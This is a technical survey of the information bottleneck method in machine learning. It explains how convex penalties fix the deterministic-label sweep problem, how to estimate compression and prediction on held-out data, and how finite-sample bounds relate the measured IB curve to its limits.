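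At β = 0, every point on the flat part of the curve is equally good, including the copy of the input. At β = 1, every point on the diagonal scores zero, so all of them are equally good. Above 1, only a constant encoder is optimal. As β increased from just above 0, a perfect optimiser would therefore stay at the corner until β reached 1 and then jump to the origin. A sweep normally adds values of β where neighbouring points are far apart, but here that only produces more copies of the corner and the origin.

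Chen and colleagues reported this clustering when they applied their mapping method to MNIST. Their points gathered near the corner, which they attributed to the fixed multiplier β.

In theory, the choice of β hardly matters if the goal is to reach the corner, where compression is strongest without making prediction worse. If f is already known, the coin-toss encoder gives every other point on the diagonal without training.

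### Labels that are almost certain

A little label noise can make the curve strictly concave, with no straight stretches. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite an earlier result that this happens if every label has some chance of occurring with every input. Different values of β can then reach different points in principle, but most values still give points close to the corner.

If Y is a fair bit X flipped 1% of the time, the exact formula gives an optimal I(X;T) of 0.998 bits at β = 0.5 and 0.81 bits at β = 0.9. Above β = 0.96, the best encoder is a constant. The left four-fifths of the curve therefore corresponds to values of β between 0.90 and 0.96, and a grid with steps of 0.1 would skip this range.

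For the general case, Kolchinsky and colleagues prove a bound. Let ε be twice the fraction of labels that differ from f(X), let K be the number of classes, and define

γ = 3ε log(1/ε) + 5ε log K.

If ε is at most one half, the best encoder at β satisfies

H(Y) − γ/(1 − β) ≤ I(X;T) ≤ H(Y) + γ/β,

and its I(T;Y) is at most γ/(1 − β) below H(Y). With ten equal classes and one label in a thousand wrong, γ is 0.087 bits. At β = 0.5 both coordinates are then within 0.17 bits of the corner. With one label in a hundred wrong, the margin grows to 1.3 bits, which is too loose to be of much use. The noisy bit suggests that the true distance is far smaller than the bound allows.

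### Squaring the compression term

The ordinary objective fails because its penalty has a constant slope, and so does the curve. Maximising F(r) − βr requires F′(r) = β, and on the diagonal F′(r) is 1 everywhere. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore square the compression term and maximise

I(T;Y) − βI(X;T)².

The condition for the best point becomes F′(r) = 2βr. The left side never increases with r, because the IB curve is concave, and the right side always increases. So they can be equal at only one value of r, whatever the shape of the curve.

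For deterministic labels we can find that value by completing the square. Write r for I(X;T). Since I(T;Y) ≤ r,

I(T;Y) − βr² ≤ r − βr² = 1/(4β) − β(r − 1/(2β))².

The right-hand side is largest at r = 1/(2β), and an encoder on the diagonal reaches it if 1/(2β) is no more than H(Y). If 1/(2β) is larger than that, the best point is the corner, because retaining more adds to the penalty without improving prediction. So the optimum for each β is

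I(X;T) = min{H(Y), 1/(2β)}.

For ten equal classes, β = 0.25 gives 2 bits, β = 0.5 gives 1 bit, and every positive β below 0.15 gives the corner. Unlike in the ordinary objective, values of β above 1 are useful, and the optimum never reaches zero. Evenly spaced points on the diagonal need unevenly spaced values of β, which we can calculate from β = 1/(2r).

The squared objective's β also depends on the unit of information. The ordinary β is a ratio of two amounts of information, so it is the same in bits and nats. The squared objective's β has units of one over information, so multiplying a value for nats by 0.693 gives the equivalent value for bits.

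### Other convex penalties

Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, show that squaring is one choice among many. They maximise

I(T;Y) − βu(I(X;T)),

where u is any increasing and strictly convex function. The best point satisfies F′(r) = βu′(r), so

β = F′(r)/u′(r).

The numerator never increases with r and the denominator always does. Each point on the rising part of the curve therefore has its own β, which becomes smaller as r grows. If the slope F′(r) is known, the formula also gives the β for a chosen amount of compression, and one training run can replace a sweep. With deterministic labels the slope is 1 all the way to the corner:

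| Penalty u(r) | β for a target r | r for a given β | Useful β, ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r² | 1/(2r) | 1/(2β) | 0.15 upwards |
| r^(1+a) | 1/((1+a)r^a) | ((1+a)β)^(−1/a) | 1/((1+a)·3.32^a) upwards |
| exp(ηr) | exp(−ηr)/η | −ln(ηβ)/η | 0.036 to 1, for η = 1 |

A practical advantage of the exponential penalty is that its useful range has an upper limit of 1/η for any problem, because no IB curve has a slope above 1.

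The shape of u affects how easy the sweep is. If u is almost a straight line, the old problem returns. With a = 0.1, all the points from 0.5 bits up to the corner correspond to values of β between 0.81 and 0.97, so small estimation errors can move a run a long way along the curve. If u is very steep, quite different values of β give nearly the same point. With the exponential penalty, doubling β lowers I(X;T) by (ln 2)/η, which is 0.69 bits for η = 1 and 0.23 bits for η = 3.

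Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues call this second effect value convergence and exploit it by choosing a target r\* and penalising exp(η(r − r\*)) with a large η. For η = 200 and a target of 2 bits on MNIST, the theoretical optimum is 1.974 bits at β = 1 and 1.963 bits at β = 8. The method also works when the curve is unknown, because the optimum depends on the curve's slope only through its logarithm. If the slope at the target were 0.001 instead of 1, the optimum at β = 1 would still be 1.94 bits. A penalty this steep behaves almost like the hard constraint I(X;T) ≤ r\*, but in single precision it overflows once I(X;T) exceeds the target by 0.44 bits, unless the program caps the exponent.

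Using the modified objectives is still the standard advice. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) recommends a squared or exponential version of the objective whenever the IB curve is not strictly concave.

### The MNIST experiment

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on handwritten digits, using a network with a two-unit bottleneck so that they could plot T directly. The encoder has two layers of 800 ReLU units followed by the two linear bottleneck units, and the network adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to their outputs. The decoder has one layer of 800 ReLU units. For each β, they trained 20 networks for 200 epochs and kept the one with the best objective value. They estimated I(X;T) with the pairwise upper bound, and their main results are for the training images.

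The ordinary objective found only three kinds of solution:

- At β = 0 the network reached the uncompressed solution near 8 nats, on the flat part of the curve.
- As soon as β was positive, the images of each digit drew together into a tight cluster, and the network reached the corner.
- From β of about 0.45 upwards, all the images collapsed into one cluster and both coordinates fell to zero.

The first two results match the theory, but the networks should not have collapsed until β = 1. At β = 0.45, the ten-cluster solution scores 1.83 bits and a constant scores zero, so the collapsed networks were far from optimal. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the early collapse to practical details of their optimisation procedure.

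A more specific explanation is that the pairwise estimate overstates I(X;T) when the encoder is nearly constant. Suppose the encoder's outputs have a small variance s² and the noise has variance σ². The true I(X;T) is then about s²/2σ² nats. The pairwise upper bound is approximately the average squared distance between two points, which is 2s², divided by 2σ². This gives s²/σ², twice the true value. Each bit that a nearly constant network retains therefore incurs twice the correct penalty, and a weak signal can improve the objective only if β is below 0.5. Variation among images of the same digit would lower this threshold a little further, which fits the observed 0.45. The estimate is accurate for ten well-separated clusters, so networks that start from a ten-cluster solution should keep that solution at higher values of β.

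The squared objective avoids this problem. When I(X;T) is small, its square is negligible compared with the gain in prediction, so moving away from a constant T always improves the objective at first. In the experiment, the squared objective gave solutions all along the diagonal, and the number of clusters fell as β rose.

If T encodes only which group of digits an image belongs to, both coordinates equal the entropy of the grouping, so every such T lies exactly on the diagonal. The table compares the clusters' entropies with the formula's value, min{H(Y), 1/(2β)}. The cluster counts come from Kolchinsky and colleagues, and we calculated the other columns for ten equally frequent digits. All information values are in bits.

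| β | Clusters | Information in the clusters | Predicted, if β is per nat | Predicted, if β is per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 2.16 to 2.52 | 3.32 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The range for six clusters covers every way of dividing ten digits into six groups. The plots are in nats. If training also used nats, the networks compressed more than predicted at the three higher values of β, while the prediction at β = 0.2 is still ten clusters. The predictions match the results much better if training squared I(X;T) in bits and only the plots used nats. We can't tell from the cluster counts which unit training used, because a training procedure that compresses too much would produce similar differences between the predicted and observed counts.

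A network that forms separate clusters cannot achieve exact agreement, because groupings of ten equally likely classes have only certain entropies. The lowest above zero is 0.47 bits, for one digit against the other nine. To retain 0.25 bits, the network would have to let its clusters overlap, so what looks like a single cluster at β = 2 may still carry a weak signal.

The gaps between possible groupings also help explain a result from Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues. They trained similar networks on MNIST with squared and exponential penalties, and I(X;T) fell in steps as β rose instead of following the smooth theoretical curve. The steps matched the number of clusters that an automatic clustering method found in T. They did not prove the connection, but they advised that if I(X;T) settles on too low a step, β should be reduced gradually until the network reaches the next one.

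### Optimal points need not be useful representations

In one run at β = 0.5, the network reduced the ten digits to three clusters, one for the 1s, one for the 7s, and one for the other eight digits. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently.

The objective does not distinguish between these groupings, because mutual information depends on how probable each group is, not on which digits are in it. With equally frequent digits, there are 45 ways to single out two of them and merge the rest, and all 45 have the same coordinates. Kolchinsky and colleagues make the same point with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the classes are equally large, merging border collies with golden retrievers gives the same compression and prediction as merging them with teapots. The objective would favour the first grouping only if it included some measure of similarity between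 classes.

The coin-toss encoder only copies the label or discards it at random, yet it can reach every point on the diagonal, so it can match the coordinates of any representation a network finds there. When labels are nearly deterministic, it is still within γ of the IB curve at every budget. A position on the curve is therefore not evidence that T has captured meaningful structure in the input.

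The deterministic information bottleneck, a 2017 variant by Strouse and Schwab, replaces I(X;T) with the entropy H(T). This rules out the coin-toss encoder, because the coin's randomness adds to H(T) without adding to prediction. But every grouping of the classes is still optimal at its own level of H(T), so the arbitrary clusters remain. The variant's ordinary objective also selects the corner for every β between 0 and 1, and squaring H(T) fixes this in the same way.

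Label smoothing, a common training technique, is very close to the coin-toss encoder. It trains a classifier on targets that put weight 1 − α on the correct class and spread the remaining α evenly over all the classes. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, takes T to be a class drawn at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities. If no input appears with two different labels and the network is flexible enough, the best T is the correct label with probability 1 − α and a random class otherwise. Given the label, T contains no further information about the image, so it lies on the diagonal, and raising α from 0 to 1 moves it from the corner to the origin. With ten equal classes, T is at 2.60 bits on both axes when α = 0.1 and at 0.90 bits when α = 0.5. Kudo trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of 102 kinds of flower with α from 0 to 0.9,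 and all of them lay on the training-set curve.

Kudo argues that label smoothing avoids the trivial solutions because it helps networks generalise in practice. But the T it produces is the coin-toss encoder with a random class in place of the blank. Any benefit must come from what smoothing does to the hidden layers, which the two coordinates of T don't measure. Kudo tested one such effect with CIFAR-10 images partly covered by MNIST digits. Smoothing made it much harder for a second classifier to recover the digit from the last hidden layer, but it did not significantly improve accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes.

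Label smoothing's solutions no longer lie on the curve when the labels show which classes are alike. The CIFAR-10H dataset has labels from several people, who don't always agree, for each of 10,000 photographs. Kudo optimised the ordinary IB objective directly on this dataset, with a separate set of probabilities for each image, and found better points on the information plane than label smoothing can reach. Kudo's likely explanation is that uniform smoothing ignores the similarity between classes. If people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, the label probabilities for cat and dog photographs overlap more, and merging those two classes loses less information about the label than merging cats with trucks.

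## Estimating compression and prediction on training and validation data

The MNIST curves from the squared objective measure compression and prediction on the training images. To learn whether a network compresses and predicts new images equally well, we have to estimate both coordinates again on held-out data. These estimates depend on the number of examples and the decoder as well as on T, so a careless comparison can show a gap between training and held-out data even when the encoder treats both the same way.

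### The evaluation protocol

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets before training starts.
2. Train the networks, and use the validation set for every choice along the way.
3. Freeze the encoder, the noise level and the decoder.
4. Draw the same number of examples, n, at random from each set.
5. Run each example through the encoder with the same noise as in training, and keep the noisy T.
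6. Estimate I(X;T) and I(T;Y) with the same formulas for all three sets.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new noise, and with new examples where a set has more than n, and report the spread.

The training values measure how well the optimiser did on the examples in its loss. The validation set, which contained 12,000 MNIST images in the nonlinear IB experiments, is used for decisions such as when to stop, which seed to keep and which β to use. These decisions favour networks that happen to do well on the validation images, so the validation values become slightly too good. The test set is not used for any decisions, so its values are the ones to report for new data.

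In step 5, the log loss has to be calculated separately for each draw of T and then averaged. Many programs instead run a noisy network several times on the same image and average the predicted probabilities before calculating the loss. That average uses several copies of T, which together can carry more information about Y than one copy, so the result may exceed I(T;Y).

### A Monte Carlo estimate of I(X;T)

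During training, the compression term is an upper bound that is quick to compute. After training, speed matters less, and we know the encoder's noise distribution exactly, so we can do better. For the curves in their 2019 paper, Kolchinsky and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces an integral with an average over random draws. For each example xᵢ, the method draws one tᵢ from the encoder and compares its density under that example's own Gaussian with its average density under all n Gaussians:

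I(X;T) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [p(tᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ p(tᵢ|xⱼ))].

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) estimates I(X;T) by subtracting the average entropy of T for a single input from the entropy of the whole Gaussian mixture. Its networks have noise in every hidden layer, so even a single input produces a mixture, which the method samples by feeding each input through the network many times. When only the bottleneck has Gaussian noise, the entropy of T for a single input has a simple formula.

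Each pass over 10,000 examples takes 100 million density calculations, which is too many for every training step but manageable for a finished network. The training bound is worth reporting beside the Monte Carlo value because the difference shows how loose the bound was. In the earlier two-cluster example, the pairwise bound was loose only where the clusters overlapped.

Using the same estimator for every method is just as important. For the tightest clusters in that example, the VIB bound was two bits above the pairwise bound. If each method were plotted using its own training bound, identical representations could appear two bits apart on the horizontal axis.

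### The ceiling at log n

The average density in the formula includes example i itself, so it is at least p(tᵢ|xᵢ)/n, and no term in the sum can exceed log₂ n. The pairwise training bound has the same limit. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out, treating n examples as the whole distribution makes H(X) equal to log₂ n, and I(X;T) can't exceed H(X). The limit is 15.9 bits for 60,000 examples, 13.3 bits for 10,000 and 8 bits for a batch of 256.

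For example, suppose an encoder sorts images into equally likely cells and T is the index of the cell. The true I(X;T) is the logarithm of the number of cells. The table gives the average estimate in bits for three sample sizes.

| Cells | True I(X;T) | n = 256 | n = 10,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 7.76 | 9.89 | 9.95 |
| 100,000 | 16.61 | 8.00 | 13.19 | 15.34 |

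With 100,000 cells, an encoder that treats training and test images alike would have an estimated information about the input over two bits higher on the 60,000 MNIST training images than on the 10,000 test images. This gap could easily be mistaken for memorisation of the training set. Using a random 10,000 of the training images removes it, though both estimates are then too low. With ten cells, sample size hardly matters, so the problem mainly affects networks that compress little.

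Halving n is a quick test for saturation. The estimate drops by almost one bit if T separates nearly every example, and barely changes if the sample is large enough.

For held-out data, we can also bound the population value from both sides. With a fixed encoder, I(X;T) is concave in the input distribution, so its value for a random sample is too low on average. To get an estimate that is too high on average, we can draw each tᵢ from a test image and build the mixture in the denominator from a different set of images, such as the validation images. The mixture then serves as a reference distribution, as in the VIB bound. If the two estimates are close, n is large enough. This argument doesn't apply to the training images, because the encoder has adapted to them.

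A wide bottleneck makes the population value harder to estimate. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give an error bound for the noisy-layer estimator that shrinks as 1/√n but grows exponentially with the number of units. They add that any good estimator needs a sample size that is also exponential in that number. The error bound covers the worst case, and the value is much easier to estimate for a representation with ten tight clusters. Still, for the same n, the bound is tighter for the five-unit bottleneck of the nonlinear IB experiments than for the 256-unit bottleneck of the original VIB network.

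### How much information a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can certify a large I(X;T) from a modest sample without assumptions about the distribution. Their theorem covers any procedure that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. With at least 50 samples, the computed bound is, with probability at least 96%, no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 33.8 bits for 10,000 samples and 39.0 bits for 60,000.

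We can't tell from a sample alone how large the population is. A population of 15 billion equally likely images has an entropy of 33.8 bits, so no representation could carry more than 33.8 bits about the image. Among 10,000 draws from this population, the chance of any image appearing twice is about one in 300. A sample of 10,000 images without repeats therefore can't rule out this population, for which any lower bound above 33.8 bits would be wrong.

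A second theorem sets a smaller limit, ln N, for a more artificial case in which someone knows the joint distribution of two variables exactly but can only sample each variable's own distribution. In the proof, McAllester and Stratos mix a 1/N share of the joint distribution into the distribution of independent pairs. The divergence of the joint distribution from this mixture is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N draws from the mixture contain nothing from the added share, so the data can't reliably show whether the share was added.

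Common estimators run into limits like these in practice. InfoNCE trains a network to pick the true partner of each example out of a batch. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, its estimate levelled off at about 7 bits with batches of 128, even though every step used fresh data. McAllester and Stratos found the same ceiling, 4.85 nats, on Gaussian variables with 106 nats of mutual information. MINE, which has no such cap, reached 35 nats on the same variables and was unstable. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* also reports that SMILE, a version of MINE with clipped outputs, overestimates mutual information when the true value is high.

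These limits hardly affect a network near the corner point, where both coordinates are about 3.3 bits. They matter for networks far to the right, where a low lower bound is not evidence of compression. Showing compression requires an upper bound on I(X;T), and the theorems do not limit upper bounds in this way. The VIB bound on held-out images is an ordinary average, so a standard confidence interval applies as long as its terms stay within a known range.

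Cross-entropy can also be estimated accurately from a limited sample. McAllester and Stratos show that its sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, even when the entropy is large. If a decoder gives every class a probability of at least 0.001, 10,000 test images are enough to estimate its true cross-entropy to within 0.14 bits with 95% confidence.

They therefore propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropies, one from a model of X alone and one from a model of X given Y. On the Gaussian variables, this gave 104 of the 106 nats. It gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translations. However, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. When they shuffled the pairs, so that the true value should be about zero, the estimates were −2.38 and −2.64 bits, because the model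 given the unrelated text predicted the test data slightly worse than the model of X alone.

### Prediction and the overconfident decoder

The usual estimate of I(T;Y) is also a difference, the label entropy H(Y) minus the cross-entropy, and it can go negative in the same way. With only ten classes, the label frequencies in each set give H(Y) almost exactly. The cross-entropy is less reliable because it also includes the gap between the decoder's predictions and the true distribution of Y given T.

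The decoder has minimised that mismatch on the training data, so the mismatch is usually small there, but it can be large on new data. Suppose T indicates one of ten digits and is always right on the training images. The decoder learns to assign almost all the probability to the digit T indicates. On held-out images, T indicates the wrong digit 10% of the time, and the nine wrong digits are equally likely. T then carries 2.54 bits about the label, regardless of the decoder.

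| Probability the decoder gives to the named digit | Accuracy | Estimated I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2.54 |
| 99% | 90% | 2.33 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 1.68 |
| 99.9999% | 90% | 1.01 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹² | 90% | −0.98 |

If the encoder stops changing but the decoder keeps training, the decoder grows more confident and the held-out point moves down this column. On the information plane, this looks as if the representation is losing information about the label. Only the fall from 3.32 bits on the training images to 2.54 bits is a real difference in the information T carries.

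Recalibrating the decoder can reveal the problem. The decoder computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities, so dividing all the scores by the same constant greater than 1 makes it less confident without changing its guesses. The validation set determines the constant, and the test set gives the new estimate. In the example, dividing the scores by 2.6 lowers the 99.99% forecast to 90% and restores the full 2.54 bits.

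A stronger test is to freeze the encoder and train a new decoder on T and Y from the validation set. This can also correct class boundaries that fit the training images but not new ones. The test set has to be kept separate, because fitting the decoder to test labels can make the estimate too high. Apart from sampling error, the original, recalibrated and refitted decoders all give lower bounds on I(T;Y) for new data, so the highest bound is the closest to the true value. If neither recalibrating nor refitting raises the bound, T probably lacks the information, although the same result would occur if the validation set were too small to train a good decoder.

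### Fano's inequality as a check

Accuracy alone also gives a lower bound on I(T;Y), one that a decoder's overconfidence can't affect. Fano's inequality, which Kolchinsky and colleagues use in their analysis of deterministic labels, limits the uncertainty about Y by the error rate e. With K classes,

H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where h is the same function as in the noisy-bit formulas. The first term covers whether the guess is wrong, and the second covers which of the other classes is correct. For ten balanced classes and 10% error, the terms are 0.469 and 0.317 bits. I(T;Y) is then at least 3.322 − 0.786 = 2.54 bits.

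| Error rate, ten balanced classes | Least possible I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.21 |
| 2% | 3.12 |
| 5% | 2.88 |
| 10% | 2.54 |

The bound equals the estimate from a decoder that assigns probability 1 − e to its guess and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. A cross-entropy estimate clearly below the bound therefore means that the decoder is miscalibrated. An estimate above the bound can still be too low, because T might contain information that the error rate ignores, such as which images are ambiguous and between which two digits.

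The error rate also has sampling noise. At 10% error on 10,000 images, one standard error is 0.3 percentage points, which shifts the bound by about 0.02 bits.

### The regression version

For a numerical target, Kolchinsky and colleagues use the mean squared error (MSE) instead of the cross-entropy:

I(T;Y) ≈ ½ log₂(Var(Y)/MSE).

This estimate treats both Y and the prediction errors as Gaussian. It is 1 bit when the error variance is a quarter of Var(Y), and negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

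When Y is Gaussian, the formula is a lower bound, because no distribution with the same variance has more entropy than a Gaussian. For the same reason, the formula overstates H(Y) for other targets. If Y is uniform, the excess is 0.25 bits, and the final estimate can be too high by up to that amount. Kolchinsky and colleagues therefore used the logarithm of the California house prices, which is closer to Gaussian. They also dropped 992 homes listed at $500,000, the value the dataset records for every higher price.

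### Nonlinear IB against VIB

Kolchinsky and colleagues used this procedure to compare the two training methods on the same small network, averaging each curve over five runs. The published table gives I(T;Y) at I(X;T) = log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. This is the corner point's compression for ten balanced classes, but for house prices it is only a shared level at which to compare the methods.

| Dataset | Data | Nonlinear IB, bits | VIB, bits | Difference |
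|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | training | 3.22 | 3.09 | 0.13 |
| MNIST | test | 2.99 | 2.88 | 0.11 |
| FashionMNIST | training | 2.85 | 2.67 | 0.18 |
| FashionMNIST | test | 2.58 | 2.46 | 0.12 |
| California housing | training | 1.37 | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| California housing | test | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.06 |

Nonlinear IB predicts better in all six rows. The log n ceiling can't explain this, because 3.32 bits is far below it for all of these datasets. The training rows are the strongest evidence that nonlinear IB optimises the objective better, because the decoders minimised cross-entropy on those examples. Both methods used the same network, so the comparison is mainly between the two compression bounds, not with VIB as originally published.

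Prediction drops by 0.19 to 0.27 bits from training to test data. The decoders may cause part of this drop. By Fano's inequality, a network that misclassifies fewer than 3.5% of the MNIST test images has I(T;Y) above 2.99 bits. Kolchinsky and colleagues call 99% accuracy on MNIST fairly straightforward to achieve, which would mean at least 3.21 bits. For FashionMNIST they give 90% to 95% as typical, or at least 2.54 to 2.88 bits. VIB's 2.46 bits is below that range, and nonlinear IB's 2.58 is near the bottom of it. If these networks reach typical accuracy, at least three of the four test values for images understate I(T;Y). Refitting the decoders would show how much of the 0.11-bit and 0.12-bit gaps between the methods comes from the representations.

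On the housing test data, nonlinear IB's 1.13 bits corresponds to explaining 79% of the variance in log price, compared with 77% for VIB. The representations differ more than the predictions do. A single direction contains 99.8% of the variance of the bottleneck activity on the test data with nonlinear IB, but only 69% with VIB. One number is enough to forecast a price, so at a fixed I(X;T), any bits VIB uses for other directions probably leave fewer for predicting the price.

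## Judging the gap between the measured curve and the limit

We have to decide which limit to use before measuring how far a network falls short of it, because a training set and the population it came from have different IB curves. The two curves can lie far apart when labels are noisy.

### Training-set and population limits

Take two equally common classes of image, and suppose that 20% of the recorded labels are wrong at random. Even someone who recognises the class of every new image can't be sure of its recorded label. The population ceiling is therefore

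I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits.

If we treat a training set of 60,000 distinct images as the whole distribution, the image determines the label, because each image occurs once with one recorded label, right or wrong. The ceiling is therefore H(Y), or 1 bit. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the input also determines the label in most real training sets for classification, even when the labeling process is noisy.

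The table compares two encoders. One outputs the true class. The other outputs the recorded label of the most similar training image, which we assume always belongs to the same true class as the input image. Both have an I(X;T) of 1 bit.

| Encoder | I(T;Y), training images | I(T;Y), new images |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Recorded label of the nearest training image | 1.000 | 0.096 |

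A training image is its own nearest neighbour, so the second encoder reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Its training point is correctly estimated at 0.72 bits above the population limit. On new images, errors in its output and in the recorded label are independent, so the two disagree 32% of the time. The first encoder looks 0.72 bits short of the training-set limit, although no encoder can do better on new images.

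The gap to the training-set limit therefore shows how well the optimiser solved its problem, while only the gap to the population limit shows how much the network could still learn about new images. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) makes the same point with an encoder that stores the training labels. For two balanced classes, this encoder reaches the corner of the training-set curve, at 1 bit on both axes, however complicated the images are, and neither information term penalises the memorising.

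Test images also usually occur only once, so treating the test set as the full distribution would again give a ceiling of 1 bit. But nobody used the test labels to choose the encoder, so it can match their random errors only by luck. With 10,000 test images and a decoder that gives 80% probability to the true class, the standard error of the estimate is 0.008 bits. A test point at 0.33 bits would therefore be strong evidence of a mistake, such as test labels leaking into training.

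### A bound for finite samples

How far can an estimate from a sample lie from the population value? Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, gave the first guarantees for the IB method. They assume that X, Y and T each take finitely many values, that the m examples are independent draws, and that the estimate Î treats the sample's frequencies as the true probabilities. For an encoder fixed before the sample is drawn, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, in nats:

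|I(T;Y) − Î(T;Y)| ≤ (3|T| + 2) · ln m · √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2m) + [(|Y| + 1)(|T| + 1) − 4]/m.

The proof first shows that replacing one example changes the estimate by at most (3|T| + 2) ln m / m, so the estimate stays close to its average. The last term then bounds the distance between that average and the true value.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, even though the problem is defined by the full table of p(x,y). But the bound is loose. With ten values of T, ten labels, 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 3.07 bits in I(T;Y), which can be at most 3.32 bits. The matching bound for I(X;T) allows an error of 0.98 bits. Guaranteeing I(T;Y) to within 0.1 bits would take about 170 million examples.

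The typical error is far smaller than this worst case. Still and Bialek calculated the average bias in *How many clusters?*. If T assigns each input to one of K clusters, the sample estimate of I(T;Y) is too high by about K|Y|/(2m ln 2) bits on average. In the same example, that is 0.0012 bits for ten clusters and 0.12 bits for 1,000. The uncorrected curve keeps rising as clusters are added, but subtracting the bias gives it a maximum. The calculation assumes enough observations of each input to estimate its label probabilities, so it doesn't apply to images that occur once.

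A trained network also violates the assumption of a fixed encoder, because training fits the encoder to the sample. Shamir and colleagues' second theorem covers this case, but its main term grows with √(|T||X|/m) · ln m. If the 60,000 training images are distinct, |X| is at least 60,000, and the theorem allows an error of more than 180 nats.

A third version of the bound contains I(X;T) and gives a formal reason to expect compressed representations to generalise better. Its constants depend on the probability of the rarest input. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that the main constant is larger than |X|, the number of possible inputs, so a useful guarantee needs more than |X|² examples. With only 60,000 possible images, that is 3.6 billion examples, enough to see every image many times. They argue that better proofs can't remove this requirement entirely, because the encoder that stores labels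 satisfies the same information constraints as one that has learned the classes.

Compression helps more when the representation doesn't depend on the training data. For that case, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed falls exponentially as the entropy of the representation falls. Even then, some distributions with an entropy of 2 bits need 2¹⁰⁰ examples to guarantee an error below 1%.

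Later bounds also restrict the encoder. The bound in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* depends on the simplicity of both the encoding function and the representation. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, still describe the theory of generalisation for learned representations as largely undeveloped.

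### The lowered curve and its optimum

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, turned the finite-sample bound into a second curve on the plane. They wrote the possible error in I(T;Y) as proportional to K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of values of T and n is the sample size. They then replaced K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of values. Subtracting the error from the sample's own IB curve F̂ gives a worst-case curve:

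F̂(r) − c · |Y| · 2^r / √n.

F̂ flattens as r grows, while the penalty doubles with every extra bit. F̂ minus the penalty therefore has a maximum, beyond which retaining more information about the input lowers the guaranteed prediction. Tishby and Zaslavsky plot the information lost about Y instead of the information retained, so the optimum is a minimum in their figure.

The constant c is unknown. If we set it to 1 bit for illustration, with ten balanced digits and 1,000 examples, the curve peaks at I(X;T) = 2.2 bits, where it guarantees 0.75 bits of prediction, compared with only 0.16 bits at the corner. With 60,000 examples, the peak moves to the corner, where the curve guarantees 2.9 bits, so more data justifies less compression.

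Tishby and Zaslavsky define two gaps between a network and the optimum. The generalisation gap is the information about Y that the network misses compared with the optimal point, and the complexity gap is the extra information it retains about X. Their figure sketches a hypothetical network, so it doesn't show how large either gap is in practice.

The lowered curve isn't a valid guarantee for a trained encoder. The nearest-neighbour encoder has two values of T, so with two labels and 60,000 images, K|Y|/√n is only 0.016, but its prediction drops by 0.90 bits on new images. The drop stays the same as the training set grows, while K|Y|/√n shrinks, so no constant c is large enough for every n. Tishby and Zaslavsky state that their bounds don't depend on the number of possible inputs, but in the theorems of Shamir and colleagues, that independence holds only for an encoder fixed in advance.

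So the curve doesn't support their conclusion that compression is "necessary for generalization". According to *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, controlling I(X;T) is one way to control performance, but it isn't necessary.

### Vertical, horizontal and objective gaps

The vertical gap, F(r) minus the measured I(T;Y), is the usual measure of a shortfall. On training data, this gap can be zero even if the network doesn't compress at all. If the network classifies every training image correctly, I(T;Y) equals H(Y), and the point lies on the flat part of the training-set curve whatever its I(X;T). Shwartz-Ziv reports that the layers of trained networks converge to the theoretical bound. For a problem with deterministic labels, closeness to the curve would be weak evidence of compression, because zero training error alone can produce it.

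The horizontal gap is the difference between the measured I(X;T) and the least I(X;T) that allows the same prediction. For the MNIST network trained with β = 0, this gap is 11.5 − 3.3 = 8.2 bits, and the vertical gap is almost zero.

Neither gap shows that a run ended at the wrong point on the curve. The MNIST networks that collapsed at β = 0.5 sat at the origin, which is on the curve. Comparing the network's objective with the best possible value at the same β, the maximum of F(r) − βr, detects this failure.

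### Dividing a shortfall into its causes

Suppose the network's true point is (r, p). The compression estimate is an upper bound that exceeds r by s, and the decoder's mismatch lowers the prediction estimate by d. The plotted point is then (r + s, p − d), and its vertical gap splits into three parts:

F(r + s) − (p − d) = [F(r) − p] + [F(r + s) − F(r)] + d.

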